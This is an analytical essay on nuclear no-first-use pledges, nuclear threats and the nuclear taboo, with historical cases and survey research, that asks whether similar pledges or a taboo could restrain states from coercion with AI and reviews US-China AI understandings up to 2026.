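A no-first-use pledge leaves even more room for threats, as India showed in 2001 and 2002. After gunmen attacked its parliament, India massed troops on the border and demanded that Pakistan stop supporting militants and hand over twenty wanted people. It also moved nuclear-capable missiles to northern Punjab, test-fired another and warned that it would answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons. India kept its pledge, because it was threatening to start only a conventional war. But Pakistan, the weaker side, would have had to choose between losing that war and starting a nuclear one. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser 2024) counts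 this among only ten occasions since 1945 when a state backed a demand for change with a nuclear threat. Pakistan made minimal concessions, which did not last.

According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, some Chinese experts are moving towards the view that China could threaten to use nuclear weapons first without breaking its no-first-use pledge, as long as it did not carry out the threat.

Even a promise that covers threats is hard to apply, because governments rarely threaten in plain words. After a North Korean nuclear test in 2016, the United States flew a nuclear-capable B-52 bomber over South Korea and called its activities a response to provocation. Hood and Cormier regard the flight as a nuclear threat that broke the UN Charter, which bans threats of force except in self-defence. American officials could equally have described it as reassurance for an ally. The Charter also does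 not settle whether nuclear deterrence in general is an unlawful threat. Hood and Cormier think most deterrence policies are lawful because they are general warnings to the world, not aimed at any particular state.

### American threats against China in the 1950s

The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons before either country had made any pledge. On 30 November 1950, soon after Chinese troops entered the Korean War in force, President Truman said that the United States would take whatever steps it needed. A reporter asked whether that included the atomic bomb. Truman replied, "That includes every weapon we have." The remark came with no specific demand, and the administration quickly retracted it. Five weeks later, Chinese and North Korean troops captured Seoul.

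President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later claimed that nuclear threats had helped persuade China to accept the armistice of July 1953, but the evidence for this is poor. *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part I* (Hood and Cormier, 2024) recounts that Dulles sent messages through Russia and India warning that the United States might intensify and widen the war. It is unclear whether the messages reached Beijing, or whether anyone there understood them as nuclear threats. Downes and Glaser find that none of the supposed channels stands up to scrutiny. Stalin, who had backed the war, died that March, and his death may explain the armistice better.

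The threats over Taiwan were clearer. In September 1954 China began shelling islands near its coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan still held. In March 1955 Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons on strictly military targets, just as one would use a bullet. China offered talks in April and the shelling died down. China resumed the shelling in August 1958. The United States sent a large fleet carrying nuclear weapons, and China eased off in October.

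Downes and Glaser classify both Taiwan crises as deterrence, because Washington wanted China not to take the islands. It is hard to tell whether such threats worked, since China may never have intended to invade. The threats did do lasting harm to the United States. In January 1955, during the first crisis, China's leaders decided to build the bomb they tested in 1964.

The American assurance of 1978 would not have protected China in the 1950s, because it made an exception for attackers allied with a nuclear power, and China was then allied with the Soviet Union.

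### Iraq in 1991

Iraq was a better test. The 1978 assurance covered it when it faced an American-led coalition over its occupation of Kuwait, and would still have covered it if it had used chemical weapons.

In January 1991, shortly before the coalition attacked, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein, warning that Iraq would "pay a terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. The letter did not mention nuclear weapons. James Baker, the secretary of state, took it to a meeting in Geneva with Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz. Baker wrote in his 1995 memoirs that he had deliberately left the impression that a chemical or biological attack could bring nuclear retaliation. Bush had privately decided, weeks before the meeting, not to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

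Bush kept the American promise, but his government benefited from Iraq's doubt that he would. The warning did not technically break the promise either, because the 1978 text covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But the warning worked only if Iraq believed that the United States might break its word, so it made the assurance less credible to every other country that relied on it.

Iraq did not use chemical weapons against coalition troops. Aziz later told the head of the UN weapons inspectors that Iraqi leaders had understood the warning as a nuclear threat and that it had deterred them. That may be true, but it was also a more dignified explanation than saying that Iraq's military had been unable to mount a chemical attack. Coalition bombing had badly damaged Iraq's ability to command its forces, the opposing troops had protective equipment, and Saddam had reason to fear that a chemical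 attack would bring the coalition to Baghdad. The warning did not deter everything it covered, since Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells.

American officials kept using this ambiguity. In April 1996 the United States signed the protocol to Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone, which bans both use and threats. The same day, a White House official said the protocol would not limit American options if a member of the zone attacked with weapons of mass destruction.

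### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine was left with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its territory, though Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to give up the warheads and join the NPT. In return, on 5 December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum, which the UN published as *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994). It has six short paragraphs:

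| Paragraph | What the three states promised Ukraine |
|---|---|
| 1 | To respect its independence, sovereignty and existing borders |
| 2 | Not to threaten or use force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows |
| 3 | Not to use economic coercion to gain advantages over it |
| 4 | To seek immediate Security Council help if it suffered nuclear aggression or the threat of it |
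| 5 | Not to use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear state |
| 6 | To consult if questions arose about these commitments |

None of the three promised to defend Ukraine. Euromaidan Press' *The Budapest Memorandum* (2014) argues that Ukraine's leaders cared far less about the nuclear assurances than about the political and economic ones, even though these mostly repeated what the signatories had already promised in the UN Charter and the Helsinki Final Act of 1975.

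Russia broke its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force in 2014, when it seized and annexed Crimea and then backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. It broke both again, on a much larger scale, when it invaded in February 2022. When Ukraine asked for consultations in March 2014, Russia stayed away. Putin argued that a revolution had created a new Ukrainian state to which Russia had no obligations. In 2016 his foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that the memorandum contained only one obligation, not to use nuclear weapons, but its other five paragraphs plainly contain obligations too.

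Russia has kept the nuclear assurance in paragraph 5 of the memorandum, since it has not used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. But it has made nuclear threats, which paragraph 5 does not mention and Russia's general assurances have never covered. On 24 February 2022, as the invasion began, Putin warned that outsiders who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. On 21 September, as Russia prepared to annex four more Ukrainian regions, he said it would defend its territory with every weapon it had and added, "This is not a bluff." The ban on threats of force in paragraph 2 is the better basis for complaint, although Hood and Cormier note that it only restates the UN Charter and that lawyers disagree about whether the memorandum is binding.

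Russia could also claim that Ukraine has lost the protection of paragraph 5. Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia with weapons and intelligence from three nuclear states, and Russia's 2024 doctrine treats such support as participation in a joint attack. One objection is that this reading would let an aggressor cancel its promise by invading a country and waiting for nuclear states to support it. The wording does not explicitly prevent that, because the exception does not specify who must have started the war.

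The September threat failed in its immediate purpose. Seven weeks later Ukraine recaptured the city of Kherson, which Russia by then claimed as its own, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. The February warning is harder to judge. NATO has not sent troops to fight, but President Biden had already ruled out sending American troops before the invasion began. Several Chinese experts cited by CEPA think Putin's threats made Western governments more cautious about arming Ukraine. If so, Russia's arsenal helped it break its promise to respect Ukraine's borders without breaking its nuclear assurance.

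Giovannini (2022), in *Negative Security Assurances After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, proposes giving states without nuclear weapons more ways to punish a breach. For example, they could write the assurances into their trade agreements, so that a nuclear threat would put those agreements at risk. Giovannini concedes that this would probably not have stopped Putin, and that some poorer countries may want the trade more than the assurance.

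In August 2013 Russia held up Ukrainian goods at the border to discourage Ukraine from signing an agreement with the European Union. Paragraph 3, the promise about economic coercion, was meant to prevent that kind of pressure, but the delays drew far less protest than the annexation of Crimea. Belarus, which had received a parallel memorandum, complained that American sanctions broke the same promise. In 2013 the American embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding, and that the sanctions were meant to protect human rights and prevent proliferation, not to gain an advantage. A ban on economic coercion has to distinguish it from ordinary sanctions, and each government will want to decide for itself which sanctions count as coercion.

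### Do nuclear weapons help a state to coerce?

Political scientists disagree about whether nuclear weapons are very useful for coercion. If they are not, pledges may have little to do with how rarely states have used these weapons to coerce others.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) studies compellent threats, which are meant to make another state change something it is doing or give something up. Deterrent threats are meant to keep a state from acting. Sechser and Fuhrmann report their fullest results in *Standoffs* (2017), a chapter that covers 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats involved several states, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs.

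They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20% of the time and others 32%. Challengers did even worse when they alone had nuclear weapons, succeeding 16% of the time. After allowing for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, they found that the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers could have been due to chance. They therefore conclude that nuclear weapons don't help threats succeed, without claiming that the weapons make success less likely.

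By contrast, Kroenig (2013) argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* that a state with more nuclear weapons than its opponent expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can accept a greater risk of one in a crisis. Suppose two states both value a disputed island at 10, and a nuclear war would do 100 in damage to the stronger one and 200 to the weaker one. Standing firm is worthwhile for the stronger state until the risk of war reaches 10%, but for the weaker one only until 5%, so the weaker state should back down first. That advantage disappears if the weaker state values the island at 20. Among 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, Kroenig found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win.

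The two studies count different things, and Downes and Glaser argue that neither tests nuclear threats. Most of the cases in both involved no nuclear threat.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Downes and Glaser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Compellent threats of any kind, 1918 to 2001 | Crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons | Compellent threats backed by a nuclear threat, since 1945 |
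| Number | 210 threats, 242 pairs of states | 20 crises, 52 pairs of states | 10 threats |
| Share with a nuclear threat | 12% of those by nuclear-armed states | 17% | All |
| Result | 20% success with nuclear weapons, 32% without | The side with more weapons wins more often | 30% success |

The definition of success also matters. Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior database, which records who won a crisis but not how. *Standoffs* points out that studies using such data often count the 1991 Gulf War as an American victory, although the demand that Iraq leave Kuwait failed and the United States had to fight. The database also records a Soviet defeat in 1964, when Belgian troops in American aircraft rescued hostages in the Congo, although Moscow had only denounced the operation and Washington had demanded nothing of the Soviets.

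Kroenig (2013) replied on the political science blog Duck of Minerva that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed. In 10 of their 29 supplementary models, having nuclear weapons made a state's threats significantly less successful, and in some models, conventional strength did too. Kroenig called such results "bizarre". The assurance dilemma, in which strength makes a state's assurances harder to believe, could help explain them. A reader of the post added that ancient Athens demanded the surrender of the far weaker island of Melos, failed to get it, and had to conquer the island.

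A more serious difficulty is that governments choose when to make threats. A weak target may give in before anyone threatens it, so the recorded threats would be those against stubborn targets. Sechser and Fuhrmann used a statistical model that allows for this and found much the same result. They also found that a smaller share of nuclear-armed states' demands concerned territory or leadership (51%, against 72% for other states), so harder demands do not explain their failures. Downes and Glaser know of no large concession made in anticipation of a nuclear threat, though a quiet one would be easy to miss.

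Kroenig's result is the more fragile of the two. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the data in *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that a state's ability to keep its weapons safe from attack mattered more than having more of them. They warned that the sample was small and that the results depended heavily on the choice of model. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) argues that researchers should expect such disagreements, because nuclear crises work in different ways and the results depend on which ones a researcher includes.

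Nuclear threats have occasionally worked. Downes and Glaser count three successes in ten cases: the American threat to Japan after Hiroshima, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. In the last case, Moscow asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and China returned to border talks. Reclassifying just one of the ten cases would change the success rate by ten percentage points. Japan is also an odd case, because the United States had already used the weapon.

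### A weapon badly suited to small demands

*Standoffs* gives three reasons why nuclear weapons are poor tools for compellence. The weapons can destroy a city but not capture it intact. A state that used them over a limited dispute would face sanctions, isolation and new enemies. A state making demands also rarely has its own survival at stake, so the target doubts that it would accept those consequences. Iran held American hostages in Tehran from 1979 to 1981 even though the United States had nuclear weapons, and Argentina refused to leave the Falklands in 1982 even though Britain had them.

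None of these reasons depends on a promise, and the timing of the threats also suggests that promises were not the main restraint. Nine of Downes and Glaser's ten threats came before the general American and Soviet assurances of 1978, but this is weak evidence that the assurances worked, because the last of the nine was in 1973 and the targets were mostly nuclear-armed states or their allies, which the assurances would not have protected. The fall in open nuclear threats probably owes more to the end of the Cold War's worst crises, and to the weapon itself, than to anything governments promised.

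AI may not have the same limits. A state could use AI-enabled cyber-attacks to close a port for an afternoon, repeat the attack if its target refused to give way, and stop when the target complied. It could also cut a country off from AI services on which its companies depend. Such threats would be easier to believe than nuclear ones because a state could carry them out with so little harm to itself. They might still fail. A country that learns how an attacker entered its network can often repair the weakness, and even threats by states without nuclear weapons succeeded only about a third of the time. But a pledge not to make AI threats would have to provide more of the restraint that, for nuclear threats, has come from the horror and clumsiness of the weapons.

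China's choice of weapons suggests that states look for tools better suited to coercion. Chinese leaders learned from a crisis over Taiwan in the mid-1990s that they had too little leverage over the United States. According to CEPA, they responded by developing offensive cyber operations, anti-satellite weapons and precise conventional missiles. Fiona Cunningham calls this strategic substitution, since it gave China ways to apply pressure without nuclear threats. CEPA thinks China would be more likely to abandon no first use if its leaders lost confidence in these weapons. A pledge that ruled out coercion by cyber-attack could therefore make China's nuclear pledge harder to keep.

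## Is there a nuclear taboo, and could coercion with AI acquire one?

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan without using theirs. One explanation is a nuclear taboo, a widely shared belief that using these weapons first is wrong in itself. Such a belief could restrain even a government that has made no pledge, and people might come to feel the same way about coercion with AI.

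### What officials said in private

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, begins with wars in which fear of nuclear retaliation cannot explain why nuclear states held back. North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq had no nuclear weapons, yet each fought a nuclear state that did not use its own, and they may even have counted on that restraint.

Tannenwald looked for the taboo in records of what American officials said to one another. If only practical considerations mattered, we would expect them to have talked about targets, stockpiles and escalation. If there was a taboo, we would also expect some of them to have called nuclear use wrong, or complained that other people thought so.

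In 1945 almost nobody regarded the use of nuclear weapons as taboo. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, later wrote that the atomic bomb had seemed as legitimate as any other explosive weapon. By the Korean War, five years later, officials hesitated to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff gave military reasons. They had too few bombs to spare from Europe, saw few good targets, and feared that a disappointing result would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. But a State Department official warned that the world would react very differently to an atomic attack than to a conventional one, even if it did no more damage.

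President Eisenhower took office in 1953 with 1,187 nuclear bombs, up from 250 in 1949, and considered them ordinary weapons. That March he told his National Security Council that the "tabu" on using them "would have to be destroyed". His secretary of state, Dulles, said that current world opinion ruled out using an atomic bomb. These remarks are Tannenwald's best evidence that a taboo existed, because both men disliked it and, speaking in private, had little reason to invent it. But in May the council approved a plan for atomic attacks on China if the Korean truce talks failed. China agreed to terms a few weeks later, so nobody knows whether the taboo would have prevented an attack.

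During the Vietnam War, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, although official policy kept that option open. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, tried to interest State Department planners in devices that would use a small nuclear explosion to propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional damage. The planners refused to consider the devices, even a version in which the explosion would occur inside the United States.

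President Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his staff drew up a plan to escalate the Vietnam War, which may have included nuclear strikes on supply routes, but he cancelled it after mass protests. His chief of staff apparently opposed nuclear use mainly because it might cost Nixon the next election. Fear of a wider war with China also restrained American leaders throughout the conflict.

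By the 1991 Gulf War, officials were defending the taboo. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the defence secretary that they were not going to "let that genie loose". The White House chief of staff reportedly said, "we just don't do things like that." This case is the weakest of the three, because the coalition expected to win without nuclear weapons. Tannenwald replies that the United States had good alternatives partly because the stigma had pushed it to develop them. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute, since non-use can then be partly attributed to the taboo whenever a government has another option.

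### Reputation, deterrence and usefulness

T. V. Paul made a weaker claim in a 2009 book, *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons*. Paul argues that leaders hold back because a nuclear strike would ruin their country's reputation and set a precedent that others might follow, even if they don't think a strike would be wrong. Nixon fits this account well, though Tannenwald would say that the taboo still constrained him through other people's beliefs.

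The two accounts differ most in an emergency. A leader who worries about reputation may accept damage to it if the gain is large enough, but one who finds nuclear use unthinkable will not weigh the gain against the damage.

A third view is that deterrence and military usefulness explain everything. Deterrence clearly explains why the superpowers did not attack each other once both could retaliate. Against weaker enemies, there were often few suitable targets for nuclear weapons, or using them risked bringing in the enemy's stronger ally. But judgements about usefulness may have been tied to moral ones. In Korea, the generals who wanted to use the bomb tended to see good targets, while those who opposed using it tended to see none. Distaste for the weapon may have influenced their military judgement, or that judgement may have decided which side they took.

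The records show that American officials treated nuclear weapons as different from other weapons and expected political damage from using them. It is harder to tell from the records whether officials acted from conscience or from concern for reputation, because most of those who had moral objections also had practical ones.

### What the public would accept

People usually reject nuclear weapons when pollsters ask about them in general terms. In March 2022, 85% of Central and Eastern Europeans said that no situation could morally justify using them, according to Horschig's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm*. People's answers change when a survey describes a war and asks them to choose.

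*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that Americans had only a weak aversion to nuclear use. Support rose sharply when a nuclear weapon was more likely than a conventional one to destroy an important target. Opponents mostly feared setting a precedent that other countries might follow, which is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a taboo.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, recreated the choice President Truman faced in 1945. In July 2015 a representative sample of Americans read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship and Congress declared war. The president could send troops to Tehran, at a cost of 20,000 American lives, or bomb an Iranian city to try to end the war. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* gives the results:

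| Alternative to the invasion | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike | 100,000 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear strike | 2 million | 47.7% |
| Conventional bombing | 100,000 | 67% |

Killing twenty times as many people reduced support by only eight percentage points. The type of weapon mattered slightly more: support was 11 points lower for a nuclear strike than for conventional bombing that killed the same number. That gap roughly measures the public's aversion to nuclear weapons in particular, and it is small for a taboo. About 59% said they would approve of either nuclear strike if the president had ordered it. But preference for a nuclear strike fell to 40.3% when the survey included a diplomatic deal as an option, according to War on the Rocks.

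Americans are not unusual in this. Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a similar experiment in four countries for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons and the British the least, while the French and Americans were about equally willing. In all four countries, support depended mainly on how well the weapon would work and how many civilians it would kill. Believing that nuclear use is always wrong made little difference. Lauren Sukin and co-authors likewise found that few people hold absolute views for or against nuclear weapons.

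The newest experiment suggests that the taboo weakens as a country's own losses grow. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave 2,957 American adults versions of the Iran story in autumn 2024 that differed in how many American troops would die if the ground war continued. When the story did not mention troop deaths, 13.8% chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranians. At 40,000 expected American deaths, 50% did. For a strike that would kill 2 million, support rose from 14.8% to 35.9%. More than a fifth chose a nuclear strike even to save 100 soldiers. But support never exceeded half, so reluctance was still common.

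### Do these surveys measure what restrains leaders?

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery objected in 2020 that such a survey cannot show how strong a norm is. People may say they would prefer a strike and still think it wrong, and a norm can restrain a government even if many citizens would break it. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) point out that the stories are fictitious and leave out real political stakes. In the Iran story, for example, nobody argues against the strike. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* notes that the fictional Joint Chiefs give no opinion, and that foreign policy experts would probably speak out in a real crisis.

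These objections are fair, but they leave part of Tannenwald's argument in doubt. She thinks the taboo works through domestic opinion, world opinion and leaders' own convictions. The surveys suggest that a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons in a costly war could win over much of the American public. They provide little evidence about leaders' convictions. Eisenhower and Nixon also acted on the opposition they expected, whatever a survey might have found.

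Some evidence suggests that world opinion would be milder than leaders fear. An article in Lawfare describes experiments in the United States and India in which 37% to 54% of respondents supported nuclear use. Support was no lower when an allied or partner country carried out the strike than when the respondents' own country did. However, none of the targets had nuclear weapons, and people in other countries may be less forgiving.

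*Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025) argues that researchers have reduced too many explanations of nuclear restraint to a debate between self-interest and morality. A leader might refrain because a strike would do too much damage to their own interests or because nobody would believe a threat to strike. Both reasons involve self-interest, but they are different. The distinction matters for AI because a cyber-attack may do little damage to the attacker's interests and also be easy to threaten.

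### How the norm formed

The first use of nuclear weapons was shocking, but it did not immediately produce a taboo. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of the atomic bombings, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president’s use of nuclear weapons* (2017). By 2015, only 46% thought the bombings had been right. Foreign opinion turned sooner. During the Korean War, American diplomats reported that Europeans were mostly hostile to using the bomb, and that officials in poorer countries suspected the United States would use it only on Asians.

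The norm also needed a bright line, a limit so obvious that everyone can tell when someone has crossed it. Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can keep to a limit without negotiating it if it is simple enough. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit, but "only small ones" leaves room to argue over what counts as small. Dulles complained that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons was false. Schelling answered that it was real because people believed in it. The planners who turned down Cohen's devices cared only whether a nuclear explosion took place, so the limit did not depend on how much damage a weapon did.

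According to Tannenwald, peace movements and non-nuclear governments then gave that belief political force by promoting the norm despite steady resistance from American officials. By 1954 the American public opposed using nuclear weapons first, well before most policymakers did.

Each crisis that ended without a nuclear strike made a later strike harder to justify. In late 1952 General K. D. Nichols, the Pentagon's main advocate of nuclear weapons, proposed using them in the Korean War to show that the United States would use any weapon it had. A strike then might have ended the taboo before it was fully formed.

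Most official pledges came after the nuclear taboo arose. Tannenwald's 2007 book dates its rise to 1953–1960, before China's 1964 pledge and well before the American and Soviet assurances of 1978. The United States fought the whole Vietnam War without using nuclear weapons before it gave non-nuclear countries a general assurance. It had given that assurance by the time of the Gulf War, but none of the officials Tannenwald quotes cited it. They talked about morality, allies and precedent.

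Pledges may still have helped preserve the norm. Tannenwald lists negative security assurances, along with nuclear-weapon-free zones and arms control treaties, among the agreements that turned public feeling against nuclear weapons into an institution. Each creates another forum in which a government would have to defend a nuclear strike. These forums could matter more as the memory of Hiroshima fades.

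### Could coercion with AI become taboo?

Eoin McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a global treaty could stigmatize governments that seek an advantage from especially dangerous kinds of AI. McNamara's model is the NPT, which stigmatizes states that try to acquire nuclear weapons outside its rules, whereas Tannenwald's taboo is against using them. A norm about use suits AI better than one about possession, because governments want advanced AI for hospitals and schools and could hardly treat having it as shameful. They might still come to condemn a particular use of it.

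Coercion with AI is too broad a category to acquire a taboo. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but a country whose banks stop working may not know whether it was attacked, who was responsible or whether AI played any part. AI also helps with ordinary intelligence, cyber and military work, so governments can no longer adopt "no AI" as a simple limit. McNamara similarly argues that AI affects all of society while nuclear weapons belong to military security, and expects governments to struggle to agree on which dangers to prioritize. Scientists helped build support for nuclear arms control, but many of today's AI experts work for companies with a financial interest in the outcome.

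No use of AI has yet shocked the public as Hiroshima did, and coercion with AI may never do so. A state could apply pressure through many small attacks, none of them shocking enough to start a movement. Nichols wanted to establish nuclear weapons as ordinary weapons, which would have required a nuclear strike. A government that wanted to do the same for AI coercion could start with a brief power cut or a few frozen bank accounts.

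The surveys are discouraging here too. If about half of Americans would accept 100,000 foreign deaths to save 20,000 soldiers, few are likely to object to a cyber-attack that kills nobody directly, especially if the alternative is a bombing campaign. In the experiment by Slovic and colleagues, people who had first considered only the strike that would kill 2 million became more willing to use a nuclear weapon when the researchers added the option of killing 100,000. A leader could likewise present an AI-enabled attack as the humane alternative to a deadlier one.

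The optimistic case is that a taboo on coercion with AI could develop from an unpromising start, as the nuclear taboo did. In 1945 most Americans approved of the atomic bombings and their leaders regarded the bomb as a legitimate weapon, and the armed forces soon built their strategy around it. By 1953 President Eisenhower was complaining about a taboo. It could constrain him even if he did not share it, because he expected allies and voters to object. The distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons also survived although Dulles thought it artificial, so an AI norm might not need a perfect technical definition. Any written pledge would also face the problem of defining what it prohibits.

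Not every norm needs a disaster first. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. However, that ban covered a narrow kind of weapon that few armies badly wanted. A large lead in AI would be far more valuable, so its holder would have more reason to resist a ban.

### Narrower acts that might carry a line

A norm against coercion with AI would be more likely to take hold if it protected particular targets. Two candidates are a rival's nuclear command system and its civilian infrastructure, such as power grids and water supplies.

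| What helped the nuclear norm | AI coercion in general | Disabling nuclear command | Shutting down civilian infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shocking first use | None yet | No publicly known case | Attacks have occurred, but no taboo followed |
| A clear line | No | Fairly clear, though spying can look like preparation | Fairly clear, though armed forces share many of the same systems |
| A visible breach | Often not | Perhaps to the victim, rarely to the public | Yes, though the culprit may be uncertain |
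| Years of restraint | No | Possibly, but outsiders cannot check | No |

Civilian infrastructure has the advantage that ordinary people would notice an attack and could campaign against it. Campaigners could also build on the laws of war, which already protect civilians. But states have attacked such systems for decades. Hackers whom Western governments linked to Russia cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, and Russia later did far more damage to the same grid with missiles and drones.

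A norm that banned only AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure might also make other attacks seem more acceptable. Tannenwald found that the nuclear taboo had this effect in the Gulf War. The coalition ruled out nuclear weapons but destroyed much of Iraq's electricity and water supply with conventional weapons, which indirectly caused many civilian deaths. A norm that protected the power grid from any kind of attack would avoid this problem, but armed forces would give up more by accepting it.

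Interference with nuclear command is the better candidate for a taboo. A state that suddenly lost contact with its nuclear forces might expect an imminent nuclear strike and launch its own weapons while it still could. Even a leader with no moral objection to coercion would therefore have reason to avoid such interference. The taboo could also cover interference by any means, so nobody would have to prove that AI had been involved.

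Secrecy is the main obstacle to a taboo on coercion with AI. A government that found foreign software in its nuclear command system might keep quiet, because announcing the discovery would reveal a weakness and show the intruder what had been found. The intruder would keep quiet too. The public would then not know to object, and Dulles thought public objections were what made the bomb unusable.

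## What restraint has been promised or proposed for AI so far?

No government has made a general pledge not to use AI for coercion, so a taboo on it would have few official statements to build on. The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI risks and to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. China has condemned using AI to dominate other countries, but it presented this as a rule for all countries, not as a promise about its own conduct. Analysts have proposed further commitments, including promises not to interfere with a rival's AI projects.

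### Keeping humans in charge

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this affirmation in their accounts of the meeting. In mid-2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described it as "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date".

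The Lima understanding covers who decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but places no limit on what they decide. A president could threaten a non-nuclear country, let AI choose the targets and personally order a first strike without violating it. The two leaders also gave up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. Its main value is in preventing accidents. A country with only minutes to check a missile warning will be tempted to automate its response, and China is moving towards that position. The understanding may also rule out one form of coercion, in which a government makes a reckless threat more believable by leaving it to a machine that nobody can call off.

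The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not continue after the American administration changed. In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks.

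The US and Chinese presidents established a regular AI dialogue at their Washington summit in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) adds that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither side promised to refrain from anything. The channel could still prevent a war if a country used it after a power grid failure to ask whether it was under attack, though a guilty government would deny responsibility just as an innocent one would.

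The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), while the Chinese ministry lists it as the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

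Accounts differ more seriously over what Trump and Xi agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes two narrower versions from the same interview: that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. An AI system that shot down a single drone on its own would break the broad version but probably neither of the narrow ones.

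China's accounts mention no such agreement. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), includes the same remark, and neither report mentions military decisions. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since governments choose what to include in these accounts, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise it has not publicly acknowledged.

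The Shenzhen understanding is also vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it will work. Its word "involved" is weaker than "control" in the Lima text. An officer who approves 500 AI-selected targets in an hour is involved in each decision but has only about seven seconds to make it. Other countries could not check whether a weapon's software waits for that approval, just as they could not check where a detargeted missile was aimed.

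Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

### Hegemony and dominance

China has come closest to addressing coercion. In December 2021, it submitted a position paper on military AI to the UN, arguing that countries should not seek absolute military advantage through AI or use it to start wars or "pursue hegemony". Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes using AI for "intervening in other countries' internal affairs" or endangering their sovereignty.

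These statements cover much of what a non-coercion pledge would, but China promises nothing in them. It has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, whereas its AI statements are advice to all countries about what they should not do. China has not said what it would do if it took the lead in AI or if others ignored that advice. In the 2023 initiative, it also condemns technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", which is a complaint about American restrictions on chip exports. China gives up little by making such statements while it trails in AI.

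China's conduct gives other governments reason for doubt. In February 2024 American agencies reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had broken into networks that run American infrastructure, apparently so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. China denied this and has accused American agencies of similar intrusions. Such access might be meant only for war, but a government could also use it to make threats.

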